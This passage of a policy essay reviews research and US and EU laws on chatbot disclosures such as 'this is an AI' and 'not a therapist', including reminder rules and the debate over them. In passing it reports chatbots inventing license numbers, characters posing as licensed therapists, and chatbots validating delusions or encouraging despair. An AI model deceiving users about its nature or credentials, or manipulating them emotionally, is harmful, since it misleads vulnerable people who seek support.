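Other things that a company tells users about its chatbot, including its name, can counteract a label. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and two colleagues in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots in random order. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called "Sam". Both followed the same script of questions about health, work, social life and personal goals.

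People wrote more to Sam than to D12, felt that they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting. They also rated Sam as more capable of feeling and acting. But they found D12 slightly friendlier and expressed stronger emotions to it. They trusted the two about equally.

Most participants suspected that Sam was also a chatbot. Laban concludes that the introduction itself, rather than a belief that Sam was human, changed how they behaved. If he is right, a notice that corrects the belief would not remove this effect. A company could truthfully tell users that "Emilie" is an AI and still get them to say more than they would to a chatbot with a serial number. But the sample of 22 people was very small, and since everybody met both chatbots, some may have guessed the purpose of the experiment and treated Sam as a person to be cooperative.

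A stronger experiment tested the effect of describing a chatbot as a companion. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three videos about large language models, each less than five minutes long. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools and covered what they are good for, and the third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. All three videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

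Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Viewers of the companion video gave higher ratings for capacities such as reasoning and remembering, averaging 5.00 compared with 4.47 for everyone else. They also gave higher ratings for the capacities that the researchers call "emotional", a group that also includes having intentions and being self-aware, averaging 2.15 compared with 1.62. The videos did not affect ratings of bodily capacities such as feeling tired. The effect of the companion video persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities it had mentioned, so viewers were not simply repeating what they had heard.

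The machine and tool videos did not lower these ratings. That is discouraging for disclaimers, because a five-minute explanation of how a chatbot works is much more than any company puts under a text box. However, the ratings already averaged around 1.6 on a scale that starts at 1, so they had little room to fall. The experiment does not show how the machine video would affect someone who firmly believes that her chatbot loves her.

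In August 2025, nine months after the first study, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and found the same effect. This time participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of a made-up chatbot called Theta, whose answers were often wrong or self-contradictory. People who saw the companion video and then worked with Theta gave language models lower ratings for thinking than people who had only seen the video (5.41 against 5.83). Their ratings for emotional capacities did not drop in the same way. Noticing a chatbot's errors may lower users' opinion of its intelligence without making them doubt that it cares.

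The machine video's one useful effect was to make viewers a little more careful with Theta, although it did not change their minds about what kind of thing the chatbot was. They agreed with Theta's self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all the groups.

Any mental health app that markets itself as a companion gives its users a message similar to the third video's, which presented AI as a companion. If the video's effect carries over, this marketing increases people's belief that the chatbot has an inner life. A notice that says "this is an AI" doesn't contradict the marketing, because the video was also about AI.

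### From policy arguments to therapy

An AI label probably also adds little for adults who seek out a chatbot for support, since they too generally know that they are talking to an AI. This might not hold for children, people in a severe crisis, or hybrid services. Some characters on Character.AI also pose as humans with a professional past, which the persuasive chatbot in the UK experiment was not instructed to do.

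The purpose disclosure is harder to apply to mental health chatbots. The chatbot in the policy experiment had a single goal that was easy to state and that many people would want to resist. A mental health chatbot's stated purpose might be to help the user feel better, and reading that would probably make her trust it more. The company may also want her to keep her subscription or to supply conversations for training its models. Those purposes would be more useful for her to know, but the company has less reason to disclose them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognize this problem and argue that purpose disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

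What counts as success also depends on the chatbot's purpose. A disclosure that halves a chatbot's influence seems protective when the chatbot is used to change someone's politics, but a person who asks for help with depression wants the chatbot to influence her. If a notice made her argue against every suggestion, she might lose some of the benefit and still be wrong about who can read her messages.

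*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that leading people to see a chatbot as politically biased made them rate it as less persuasive and slightly lowered their trust in AI chatbots in general. A warning about one bad mental health app could therefore put people off a better one.

People are also more attached to a confidant than to an opinion. The UK participants rated the importance of their assigned policy at about 43 out of 100, and they had never talked to the chatbot before. A user who has confided in the same chatbot every night for months has much more to lose by accepting that it doesn't care about her. The closest evidence is the German experiment on closeness, but it lasted only 15 minutes and excluded anyone with mental health problems. The studies of empathy were also short. According to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting,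 but only if we think they're human*, which discusses Rubin and colleagues' work, longer emotional support still needs testing.

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) observe that studies conflict on whether support from an AI feels meaningful, so the effect of a label on that feeling may well differ between groups of users. A purpose disclosure might also lose its effect once people have seen it many times.

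### The untested notice: "not a therapist"

All of these experiments varied what people heard about identity or purpose. No published experiment appears to have varied a qualification disclosure, such as "I am not a licensed therapist", in a mental health conversation and measured what people believed, though one may exist that is hard to find. This gap is serious because companies rely on such disclosures when critics accuse their chatbots of posing as professionals.

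Researchers use disclaimers in their own studies. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025), a chatbot guided people through a technique for questioning negative thoughts. Every session began with a statement that the chatbot was not a replacement for professional counseling. Because everyone saw the statement, the study can't show what effect it had.

The chatbot's hidden instructions included the words "You are a cognitive behavior therapist". If the researchers had shown users those instructions, as in the UK experiment, some might have realized that the chatbot had only been told to act as a therapist, while others might have taken the words as confirmation that it was one. The team also read the chat logs several times a day and picked out high-risk conversations for a therapist to follow up. So a user who assumed that somebody would notice if she was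 in danger would have been right, whatever the opening statement led her to expect.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) is the closest thing to a test. In this survey, 52 people rated short paragraphs with lines such as "not medical advice" in different positions, and the position made no significant difference. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the survey involved no conversation.

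The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr collected their 1,500 conversations in six days. Researchers could give people the same supportive chatbot with different notices, including one about its qualifications and one about who can read the conversation. They could put some notices in the chatbot's replies. Flathers and colleagues found that most current models leave such notices out of their replies.

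Afterwards, researchers would need to measure each of the four beliefs with questions about the participant's own conversation, not chatbots in general. They might reasonably hesitate to leave distressed people without any notice. They could show everyone the AI label and vary only the rest, and would lose little because the label alone hardly changed anything in the UK experiment.

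## The laws: which notices are required, when, and in what words

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared them in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* and found that all twelve require companies to tell users clearly that they are communicating with an AI and not a human. That message made no measurable difference in the UK experiment. The laws differ in who must receive it and how often. Several also restrict what a chatbot may claim about itself, which may matter more.

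### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) in October 2025, and it took effect the following January. It covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots, video game characters that can only talk about the game, and most smart speakers.

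The definition depends on what a system can do, so it probably includes ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions. TechNet, a trade association, complained about this breadth while the bill was pending, according to *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (Bennett, 2025), an analysis for legislators.

For the general public, the law requires one notice about what the chatbot is, and only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The company must then issue a clear and conspicuous notification that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". Most adults know that an ordinary assistant is an AI, so the company behind one has a good argument that it doesn't have to notify them under this clause. The law also doesn't specify when the notification must appear or whether once is enough.

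The test is what a reasonable person would believe, whatever the actual user believes. Bennett describes a Belgian father in his thirties who confided in a chatbot called Eliza about the climate crisis, came to believe it was a real person, and later took his own life. An identity notice might have given him information he lacked. But a law like California's would not have required one if most people would have recognized Eliza as software.

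The clause matters more on a site like Character.AI, where characters pose as human professionals, but the company was displaying an AI notice there well before the law took effect.

If the company knows that a user is under 18, it must tell them that they are interacting with AI, even if nobody would mistake the chatbot for a human. During "continuing companion chatbot interactions," it must also, by default, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. "By default" suggests that somebody can turn the reminder off, but the law does not specify who.

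The word "knows" limits when the rule applies. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, warned legislators that companies can easily ignore a rule that depends on their actual knowledge of a child's age. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, describes a partial remedy in a separate California law, which treats a developer as knowing a user's age range if it receives an age signal from a phone's operating system or an app store.

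SB 243 also requires two notices for users of any age. Companies must disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, and they must refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The crisis referral is the only notice in the law that depends on what the user has just typed. Some of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed wanted privacy notices that worked in a similar way.

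SB 243 does not require a company to tell users that its chatbot is not a therapist, that it has no license, or that the conversation is not confidential. A 17-year-old who chats for ten hours could receive three reminders that mention none of these facts.

### What the legislature took out

An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to notify every user at the start of any interaction and at least every three hours after that, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 243* (2025). It also called for regular audits by independent third parties, with public summaries of the results.

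Amendments on September 4, 2025 limited the three-hour notice to users known to be minors, added the reasonable-person test, and replaced the audits with self-reporting. The Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support and called the result "little more than value signaling".

The industry's objections to the bill deserve some weight. TechNet and its allies argued that general-purpose models were much less likely to confuse users about whether they were talking to a bot, which fits the interviews and experiments. They also objected to letting individuals sue, because a glitch that delayed a single three-hour notice might then cost a company money. The final law kept the right to sue, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation, but only for people injured by the violation.

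Adults probably lost little that would have changed their beliefs, because the notice in the July version would still have told them only that the chatbot was artificial and not human. Losing the audits may matter more, since outside auditors could have reported whether the notices were appearing.

### The end of California's three-hour notice

The notice for minors will not last long either. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed a set of bills on children's internet use (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of them, SB 1119, deletes all of SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminder (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*).

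The replacement starts on July 1, 2027. A company that lets children use its chatbot must have a way to tell them that they are dealing with an AI, in language and a format suitable for children. It must repeat this notice "periodically during extended interactions". The law does not define "periodically" or "extended".

The new law by default limits a child to one hour of chat in a continuous session and two hours in a day, though a parent can change these settings. Under these defaults, a reminder due after three hours of continuous chat would never appear.

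California may require no recurring notice for minors in the first half of 2027, before the new notice starts. The section that deletes the old notice has no starting date of its own, and most California bills take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them. Another bill, SB 300, would have kept the three-hour notice, but the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on August 30, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 300*, 2026).

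SB 1119 goes further in trying to ensure that children understand what they read, calling for disclosures "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child". By January 2028, companies must also test their interfaces with children and parents to check that both groups can find and use the safety features. Consent researchers would approve of these requirements, but they might add that a child can notice and understand a message without applying it to herself.

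### New York and Utah

Unlike California, New York requires recurring notices for users of any age. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), in force since November 2025, a company must notify users that they are "not communicating with a human" at the beginning of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. The law has no reasonable-person test, so a company can't skip the notice on the grounds that users already know they're talking to a chatbot.

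In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, State Assembly member Alex Bores explained why the notice should be repeated. He said that people know they are using an AI but start to treat it like a human and react accordingly, and that a reminder "interrupts that process" of becoming attached. By this reasoning, the notice is meant to weaken an attachment, which is closer to the belief that the chatbot cares, rather than to correct a mistaken belief that the chatbot is human. Whether a reminder can do that is a question for the research on repetition.

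If attachment is the problem, though, the required words are an odd choice, because they cover only whether the user is talking to a human. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a bill from March, would also have required the notice to say that the companion cannot feel human emotion, but the clause that became law leaves this out.

Utah's H.B. 452, in force since May 2025, covers mental health chatbots, which hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. The law applies if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. Before the first use, the supplier must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and not a human. It must do so again when a user returns after more than seven days away, and whenever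 a user asks.

Utah's law defines the chatbots it covers by their resemblance to therapy, and even mentions confidentiality, but the notice it requires only tells users that the chatbot is an AI. A user could believe that notice and still think the chatbot is a qualified therapist.

Requiring a chatbot to say it is an AI when a user asks seems sensible, because it puts the information in the conversation when she wants it. The chatbots on Instagram invented license numbers when users asked them directly, so a rule that also required truthful answers about licenses or confidentiality would help more.

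### Other states, Congress and the European Union

Most of the twelve state laws cover chatbots that have humanlike features and sustain relationships. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, so they more clearly cover general-purpose assistants that people confide in. Washington has the broadest rule against chatbots claiming to be human. Tobey and colleagues explain that companies there will have to prevent a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human, while several other states have that rule only for minors.

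Washington's rule suits Character.AI better than another label would because it targets a character's insistence that it is a person. A line under the text box has to compete with that claim. The Washington and Colorado laws both take effect in 2027. Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules on August 11, 2026, which Tobey and colleagues think may shape how the state enforces its law.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. Providers don't have to do this if the fact would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This test resembles California's and has the same weakness, because the people most likely to be confused are not especially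 well-informed or circumspect. Article 50 does not require providers to repeat the notice.

The GUARD Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is much more demanding. In its original form, it would require every chatbot to disclose, at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, that it is an AI and not a human. The chatbot would also have to disclose, at the start and at regular intervals, that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services, and that users should consult a licensed professional for such advice. Of all the notices these measures require, this second one comes closest to "this is not a therapist".

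The bill would also bar minors from using AI companions. At the end of October 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

The table compares the notices about what the chatbot is. It leaves out crisis referrals.

| Measure | Who gets the notice | When it first appears | Repeated | Required content | In force |
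|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, general rule | Any user, if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | Not specified | Not specified | Artificially generated, not human | January 2026 |
| California SB 243, minors | Users the company knows are under 18 | Not specified | At least every 3 hours of continuing interaction | Not human; take a break | January 2026, until SB 1119 removes it |
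| California SB 1119 | Under-18s | Not specified | "Periodically" in extended interactions | Interacting with an AI | July 2027 |
| New York Section 1702 | Any user | Start of an interaction, at most once a day | At least every 3 hours | Not communicating with a human | November 2025 |
| Utah H.B. 452 | Users of mental health chatbots | Before first use | After more than 7 days away, and on request | An AI, not a human | May 2025 |
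| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Anyone to whom it isn't obvious | First interaction at the latest | No | Interacting with an AI | August 2026 |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Any chatbot user | Start of each conversation | Every 30 minutes (AI); at regular intervals (services) | An AI, not a human; no psychological or other professional services | Bill only |

### Twenty-five minutes a day

A reminder required every three hours may never reach someone who uses a chatbot in short sessions. Suppose a woman talks to one about her depression for 25 minutes every evening. After 30 days, she has spent 12.5 hours with it, but if each evening counts as a separate interaction, she has never talked long enough to get a three-hour reminder.

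In New York, she would see 30 notices, each at the start of a conversation. In Utah, if the app counts as a mental health chatbot, she would see one before her first conversation and no more unless she asked, because she never stays away for a week. In California, she might see none, since a reasonable person would probably know they were talking to a chatbot. Under the GUARD Act, she would see both notices at the start, but she would stop each evening five minutes before the half-hour reminder.

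SB 243 does not define "interaction", so someone could argue that a chat thread she keeps open all month is one continuing interaction, which would entitle her to four reminders if she were a minor. But the law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions", which suggests that each conversation counts as a separate interaction.

Bennett quotes an estimate that Character.AI users average about two hours a day on the site. The estimate comes from a website that compiles statistics, so it may not be very accurate, but at that average, even someone who spent the whole time in one sitting would stop an hour before the three-hour notice. The notice will mainly affect people who chat for much longer than average. Lawmakers may have been most worried about those people, but users who wrongly believe their chats are confidential can be harmed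 in the first five minutes.

### Bans on claiming to be a therapist

Other laws restrict what the chatbot, or the company advertising it, may claim, rather than requiring a notice. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's existing rules on professional titles to AI. Companies may not use terms in an AI system's advertising or functionality that imply it has a healthcare license or that a licensed human is providing its advice. Character.AI's "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" tagline seems like a clear violation.

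AB 489 forbids claims that a chatbot has a license, but it does not require a company to announce that its chatbot has none. The law may not have stopped such claims. In April 2026, the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026) reported concerns that platforms were still deploying chatbots that claimed to be licensed doctors and psychologists, "despite recent legislation targeting such activity".

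Several of the twelve companion laws have similar bans, and at least eight states have separate laws for mental health chatbots. Colorado's companion law also covers claims to be other licensed professionals, such as dietitians and attorneys. In February 2026, a New York Senate committee approved a bill against AI that impersonates licensed professionals, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026).

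Unlike a disclaimer, a ban of this kind works even for users who never read small print, provided companies obey it. But it can't help a user who arrives already mistaken, like the student who assumed that ChatGPT would keep her disclosures private.

Some laws restrict AI therapy itself as well as claims about it. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Connecticut's law, with narrow exceptions, prohibits companies from offering minors a companion chatbot foreseeably capable of "offering mental health services". From July 2027, California will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children, unless the product is a federally regulated medical device and subject to HIPAA.

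A ban on AI therapy gives companies another reason to insist that their products aren't therapy. An app could offer the same conversations as "wellness coaching" and add a disclaimer, which would serve mostly to keep the company outside the ban. Utah's definition is harder to get around because it also depends on what a reasonable person would believe, so a disclaimer might not be enough if everything else about the app suggested a therapist.

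The April 2026 version of California's SB 903 regulated how licensed professionals use AI in psychotherapy, so it was aimed more at therapists than at companion apps. The final bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, but Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

### New York's ban on pretending to care

New York went much further for children with S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, the law bars companies from offering 12 categories of features to users under 18. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists several, including output that suggests the AI is human, misleads users about the AI's lack of sentience, or implies a personal or professional relationship with the user. The ban also covers flattery and emotional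 appeals.

Brinsa (2026) writes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that a chatbot also may not use what a child told it about health or personal matters more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This rule removes one reason to believe that the chatbot cares, because a chatbot that brings up last week's argument with a parent can easily seem to have been thinking about it.

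The rule could also make the chatbot less safe. Brinsa repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The rule might bar the chatbot from using the earlier message about the allergy. The forum also asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" would count as encouragement or as illegal flattery. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, objects that the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools, and that its vague language raises free-speech concerns.

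These objections show how hard it is to regulate a chatbot's warmth. A disclaimer avoids these problems, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from telling a lonely 14-year-old that it missed her.

California's SB 1119 addresses the same belief more mildly. From July 2027, companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion, that it understands her because of their special relationship, or that she should rely on it for emotional support. A company that does so may comply even if its chatbot occasionally makes one of these claims. New York's law has no comparable allowance, according to Brinsa, and the Future of Privacy Forum is unsure whether one unexpected reply would be enough to make a company liable.

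### Which of the four beliefs the laws address

The laws focus by far the most on the chatbot's identity, although users seem less likely to be wrong about that than about anything else the notices cover. All twelve states, Utah's mental health law and the European Union require a notice about it.

Lawmakers have mostly addressed chatbots' qualifications through bans rather than required notices. A chatbot that never mentions a license complies with AB 489, whatever users believe about its competence. The GUARD Act is an exception because the original bill, if Congress passed it, would require a notice about qualifications for everyone before anyone had found out what effect the notice has.

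Lawmakers have mostly tried to prevent children, not adults, from believing that a chatbot cares about them. New York's S9051B may give adults some of the same protection, because it requires companies to verify ages, and Brinsa writes that every user gets the child's version until they prove they are an adult. An adult who skips the age check would then get a chatbot that isn't allowed to claim to have feelings. But someone who has spent months with an affectionate companion may well complete the check to get it back.

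The clearest mistakes in the interviews were about confidentiality, which none of the notices in the table mentions. SB 1119 does require one related disclosure. If a child's account is linked to a parent's, the company must tell the child that it may notify the parent when it detects signs of a risk to the child's safety. This corrects an assumption of total privacy and tells the child that someone might step in. Joshua Enneking, who allegedly expected ChatGPT to alert someone, was 26, so a rule like this would not have covered him.

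Lawmakers can also make chats more confidential, which brings the law closer to what users already believe. Utah's law restricts suppliers from selling or sharing users' health information and what they type, with some exceptions. SB 1119 bans the sale of children's personal information gathered through a companion chatbot. Neither rule creates a therapist's duty of confidentiality, and a court could presumably still order a company to hand over its records. But such rules benefit users equally whether or not they read privacy policies. Many people in the interviews never read them, so these rules may protect them better than a notice could.

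### Checking whether companies comply

From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and to describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The law limits the reports to that information, so they can't include how many users saw a notice that the chatbot is an AI or how many believed it.

SB 1119 restores the independent audits that the legislature cut from SB 243. The first audits of chatbots already on the market are due by January 2029, and auditors must describe how companies tested whether their safeguards work. The public will see only summaries, because the full reports remain confidential if the attorney general obtains them. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably excludes most specialist companion apps until then.

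Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of SB 1119 and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. New York's attorney general can sue over violations of S9051B, and Levy reports that the penalties could include shutting down the chatbot. States may not need a chatbot law to act. Eight sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

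Anyone with an account can check for a notice, as Hengesbach and Winters did on Character.AI in January 2026, the month SB 243 took effect. They found a line about AI under the text box and a statement about licenses that disappeared. The law requires a notice like the line about AI in some circumstances, but it never requires one like the statement about licenses.

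## Recurring reminders: evidence and argument on repetition

New York's lawmakers chose a reminder every three hours before anyone had published a test of one. Still, no experiment or field study appears to have repeated a "not human" or "not a therapist" notice through a long conversation, or over several weeks, and then measured what users believed. People who argue about reminders therefore rely on interviews with chatbot users, experiments with a single notice, and research on repeated warnings in other fields.

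The single AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had no measurable effect, and nearly everyone who didn't see it still knew they were talking to a chatbot. Repeating the label is unlikely to teach much to people who already know this. But a repeated notice might break up a long session, remind users of something they know but aren't thinking about, or upset them.

### The missing test

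Two trials of chatbot use were long enough to test recurring reminders, but both studied other questions. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing games. Either team could have tested reminders by showing one daily to half of its chatbot users.

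In Kokal's interview *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (2026), Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, explained the gap in the evidence. The people who matter most for this research are in emotional crisis, which is hard to approximate in a lab, and an ethics board would be reluctant to approve the attempt. Chatbot companies already have the relevant conversations. Laestadius would like them to share the data with researchers and commit to disclosing the findings, whatever they are.

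The new laws may have made this easier. A company could compare New Yorkers' conversations before and after the state's rule took effect with conversations in states without one. This would work only if the company hadn't turned on reminders everywhere at once. Chat logs would also show changes in behavior more clearly than changes in belief. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

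### Why a reminder might make things worse

In February 2026, Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, published an opinion piece in Trends in Cognitive Sciences arguing against mandatory reminders. Some steps in its argument have much better support than others.

They start by observing that people who seek out a chatbot know what it is. Their earlier research on Replika, which its maker clearly advertises as an AI, found that users formed long friendships and romances with the chatbot while fully aware that it was an AI. Interviews and experiments with other chatbots mostly support this. There may be exceptions. Researchers quoted in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) believe that some users don't know that chatbots aren't real, and suggest that reminders in the chat could help. Laestadius allows for this by limiting her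 claim to people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation", according to UW-Milwaukee.

So knowing that a chatbot is a machine doesn't prevent attachment, but it may weaken it, as the AI label did in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment.

The argument's next premise is that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. Campos-Castillo explains in Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026) that people expect a chatbot not to judge or tease them, or turn others at school or work against them. One woman Kwesi and colleagues interviewed gave this reason for telling ChatGPT about her traumatic experiences. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) also links deep self-disclosure to seeing the AI as non-human while feeling that it follows the user's way of thinking. This was a correlation, and people who disclose a lot may have rated the AI's thinking as more like their own in retrospect.

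However, people wrote less when they thought their partner was an AI, both in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment and in the small one with "Sam" and "Chatbot D12". Most of these participants were probably not looking for a safe place to confess something. Socially anxious people may be different. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, mention research in which knowing that a system is artificial can increase their trust and self-disclosure. So this step in the argument seems to hold for some users, but not for people in general.

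Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that a reminder could lead people to disclose more, and so become more attached. The link from disclosure to attachment is fairly safe, since Campos-Castillo cites decades of research showing that sharing intimate details strengthens attachment. The claim that a reminder would increase disclosure is conjecture. A user who already knows she is talking to a machine learns nothing from the reminder, so it could only affect her by bringing that fact to mind. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who defended the three-hour reminder, also expects it to work this way, but he thinks it will reduce attachment. Nobody has measured whether reminders increase or reduce attachment, or whether the effect is big enough to matter.

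They also worry about distress. Some users say they get real comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't human, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". A reminder could plausibly bring on that sadness, especially in a lonely person, but no data show this. Laestadius told Kokal that some Replika users had described feeling suicidal after their chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion. This is serious evidence about a companion that suddenly changes its personality, but weaker evidence about a line of text that leaves the character as it was.

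Most alarmingly, Campos-Castillo suggests a link between reminders and suicide. She says that a reminder that a companion "cannot be reached in this reality" might lead a vulnerable person to think of leaving this reality to join it. She points out that a young person who died by suicide had said in a final message that they wanted to join the chatbot. She also mentions news reports that two teenagers who died had written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. She acknowledges that it's unclear whether their interest in that community led to risky chatbot use, or whether other troubles led to both.

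This evidence shows that a few very vulnerable people have thought of a chatbot as living somewhere they might go, but none of it involves a reminder. Such cases are a good reason to be careful with phrases such as "not real", though they could equally be a reason to tell these people more plainly that there is nobody there to join. The possible harm from reminders is serious enough that researchers should look for it in any trial, but there is no basis yet for estimating how likely it is.

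Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the risk of a reminder depends on the subject of the conversation, so one might do less harm in an ordinary conversation than in one about loneliness. They want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. Laestadius would also prohibit chatbots from lying about what they are.

She also told Kokal that a person can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it's "a bit sentient", which complicates her own argument. If so, these users still have a belief to correct, but repeating that the chatbot isn't human won't correct it. Campos-Castillo describes New York's reminder as also telling users that the AI cannot feel human emotion. The clause in force doesn't require those words, but a notice that included them would come closer to correcting this belief, and would probably be more painful to read.

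### What a description of the chatbot changed

Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, raise a different doubt about reminders, though they did not test any. They recruited 46 adults at fairs, shops, campus centers and a museum, and had each chat for 15 minutes with a Replika character called Jackie. Half had first read that Jackie offered social connection "without any mind or emotion behind it", and the other half that Jackie's warmth came from "deep mind and emotion".

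Participants then rated Jackie's potential as a companion on two seven-point scales. One covered feeling in sync with Jackie and cared for, and the other feeling inspired and improved by the exchange. People who had read that Jackie had a mind gave higher ratings on the first scale (p = 0.04) but not on the second (p = 0.57). Ratings were low in both groups.

Banks and Li report a difference of 0.42 points on the first scale. That doesn't fit their other figures, because with 46 people and ratings this spread out, a difference of 0.42 would not be significant. The rest of their statistics imply a difference about twice as large.

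The descriptions had less effect on what people believed. The "mindless" group rated Jackie's capacity to feel 0.22 points lower than they had earlier rated that of AI in general, and the other group rated it 0.11 points higher, but the difference between the groups was not significant. At the end, the groups also did not differ significantly in whether they described Jackie as a warm, empathetic entity or as a program. Reading a single paragraph before the chat seems to have slightly changed how companionable Jackie felt without clearly changing beliefs about Jackie's mind.

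Banks and Li argue from these results that reminders suggesting an AI companion has no mind could reduce the benefits people get from it. They also question what a repeated reminder adds if people are already this skeptical. They suggest that it might be better to let users stay open to the possibility that an AI has a mind.

The experiment can't answer these reasonable questions. It had no group that read a neutral description, so the "mindless" text may have lowered the ratings, or the other text may have raised them. Only two of the 46 participants regularly used an AI companion. Skeptics who are new to a chatbot have little to gain from a reminder and little comfort to lose, while someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might gain or lose much more. Leaving that person uncertain would also let companies keep hinting that their products have feelings, and it is hard to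 reconcile with Laestadius's view that marketing should never be ambiguous about what a chatbot is.

Beliefs about a chatbot seem to matter over longer periods. In the three-week Replika trial, how humanlike people found the chatbot helped explain how much it affected their social lives, although they were not randomly assigned to see it as more or less humanlike. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) recommends reminding users that the relationship is one-sided, also without testing such reminders. It found that people's perceptions of their own AI companions strongly predicted how they saw a generic "Study Bot", and that this bot produced the usual pattern of attachment from the first week. Users who see a reminder on their first day with a new app may therefore already hold beliefs they formed on an old one.

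### The case for persistent disclaimers and forced breaks

After reading the seven lawsuits against OpenAI, Bélisle-Pipon recommends that regulators require "persistent, visible disclaimers" of an AI's nature and restrict words such as "coach" and "confidant" in marketing. In high-risk conversations, he wants the chatbot to say "I am an AI, not a human" and stop validating what the user says. He expects persistent disclaimers to disrupt a user's false belief that the AI is conscious or feels empathy.

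Bélisle-Pipon's article gives little reason to expect a persistent disclaimer to work. Nobody in the lawsuits tried one and found that it worked. He writes that existing safety features, including disclaimers, are "easily bypassed or ignored" and give users a false sense of security. He may mean that the current features are badly designed, but a more visible statement that the chatbot is an AI would still not mention consciousness or empathy.

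Bélisle-Pipon's proposal for high-risk moments conflicts most directly with Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who think a reminder is most dangerous when a lonely person is in distress, but the two sides have somewhat different situations in mind. In Bélisle-Pipon's cases, the alleged harm came from a chatbot that agreed with delusions or encouraged despair, so he wants it to stop. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo imagine a person whose only comfort is the chatbot and who learns from the reminder that she is even more alone than she felt.

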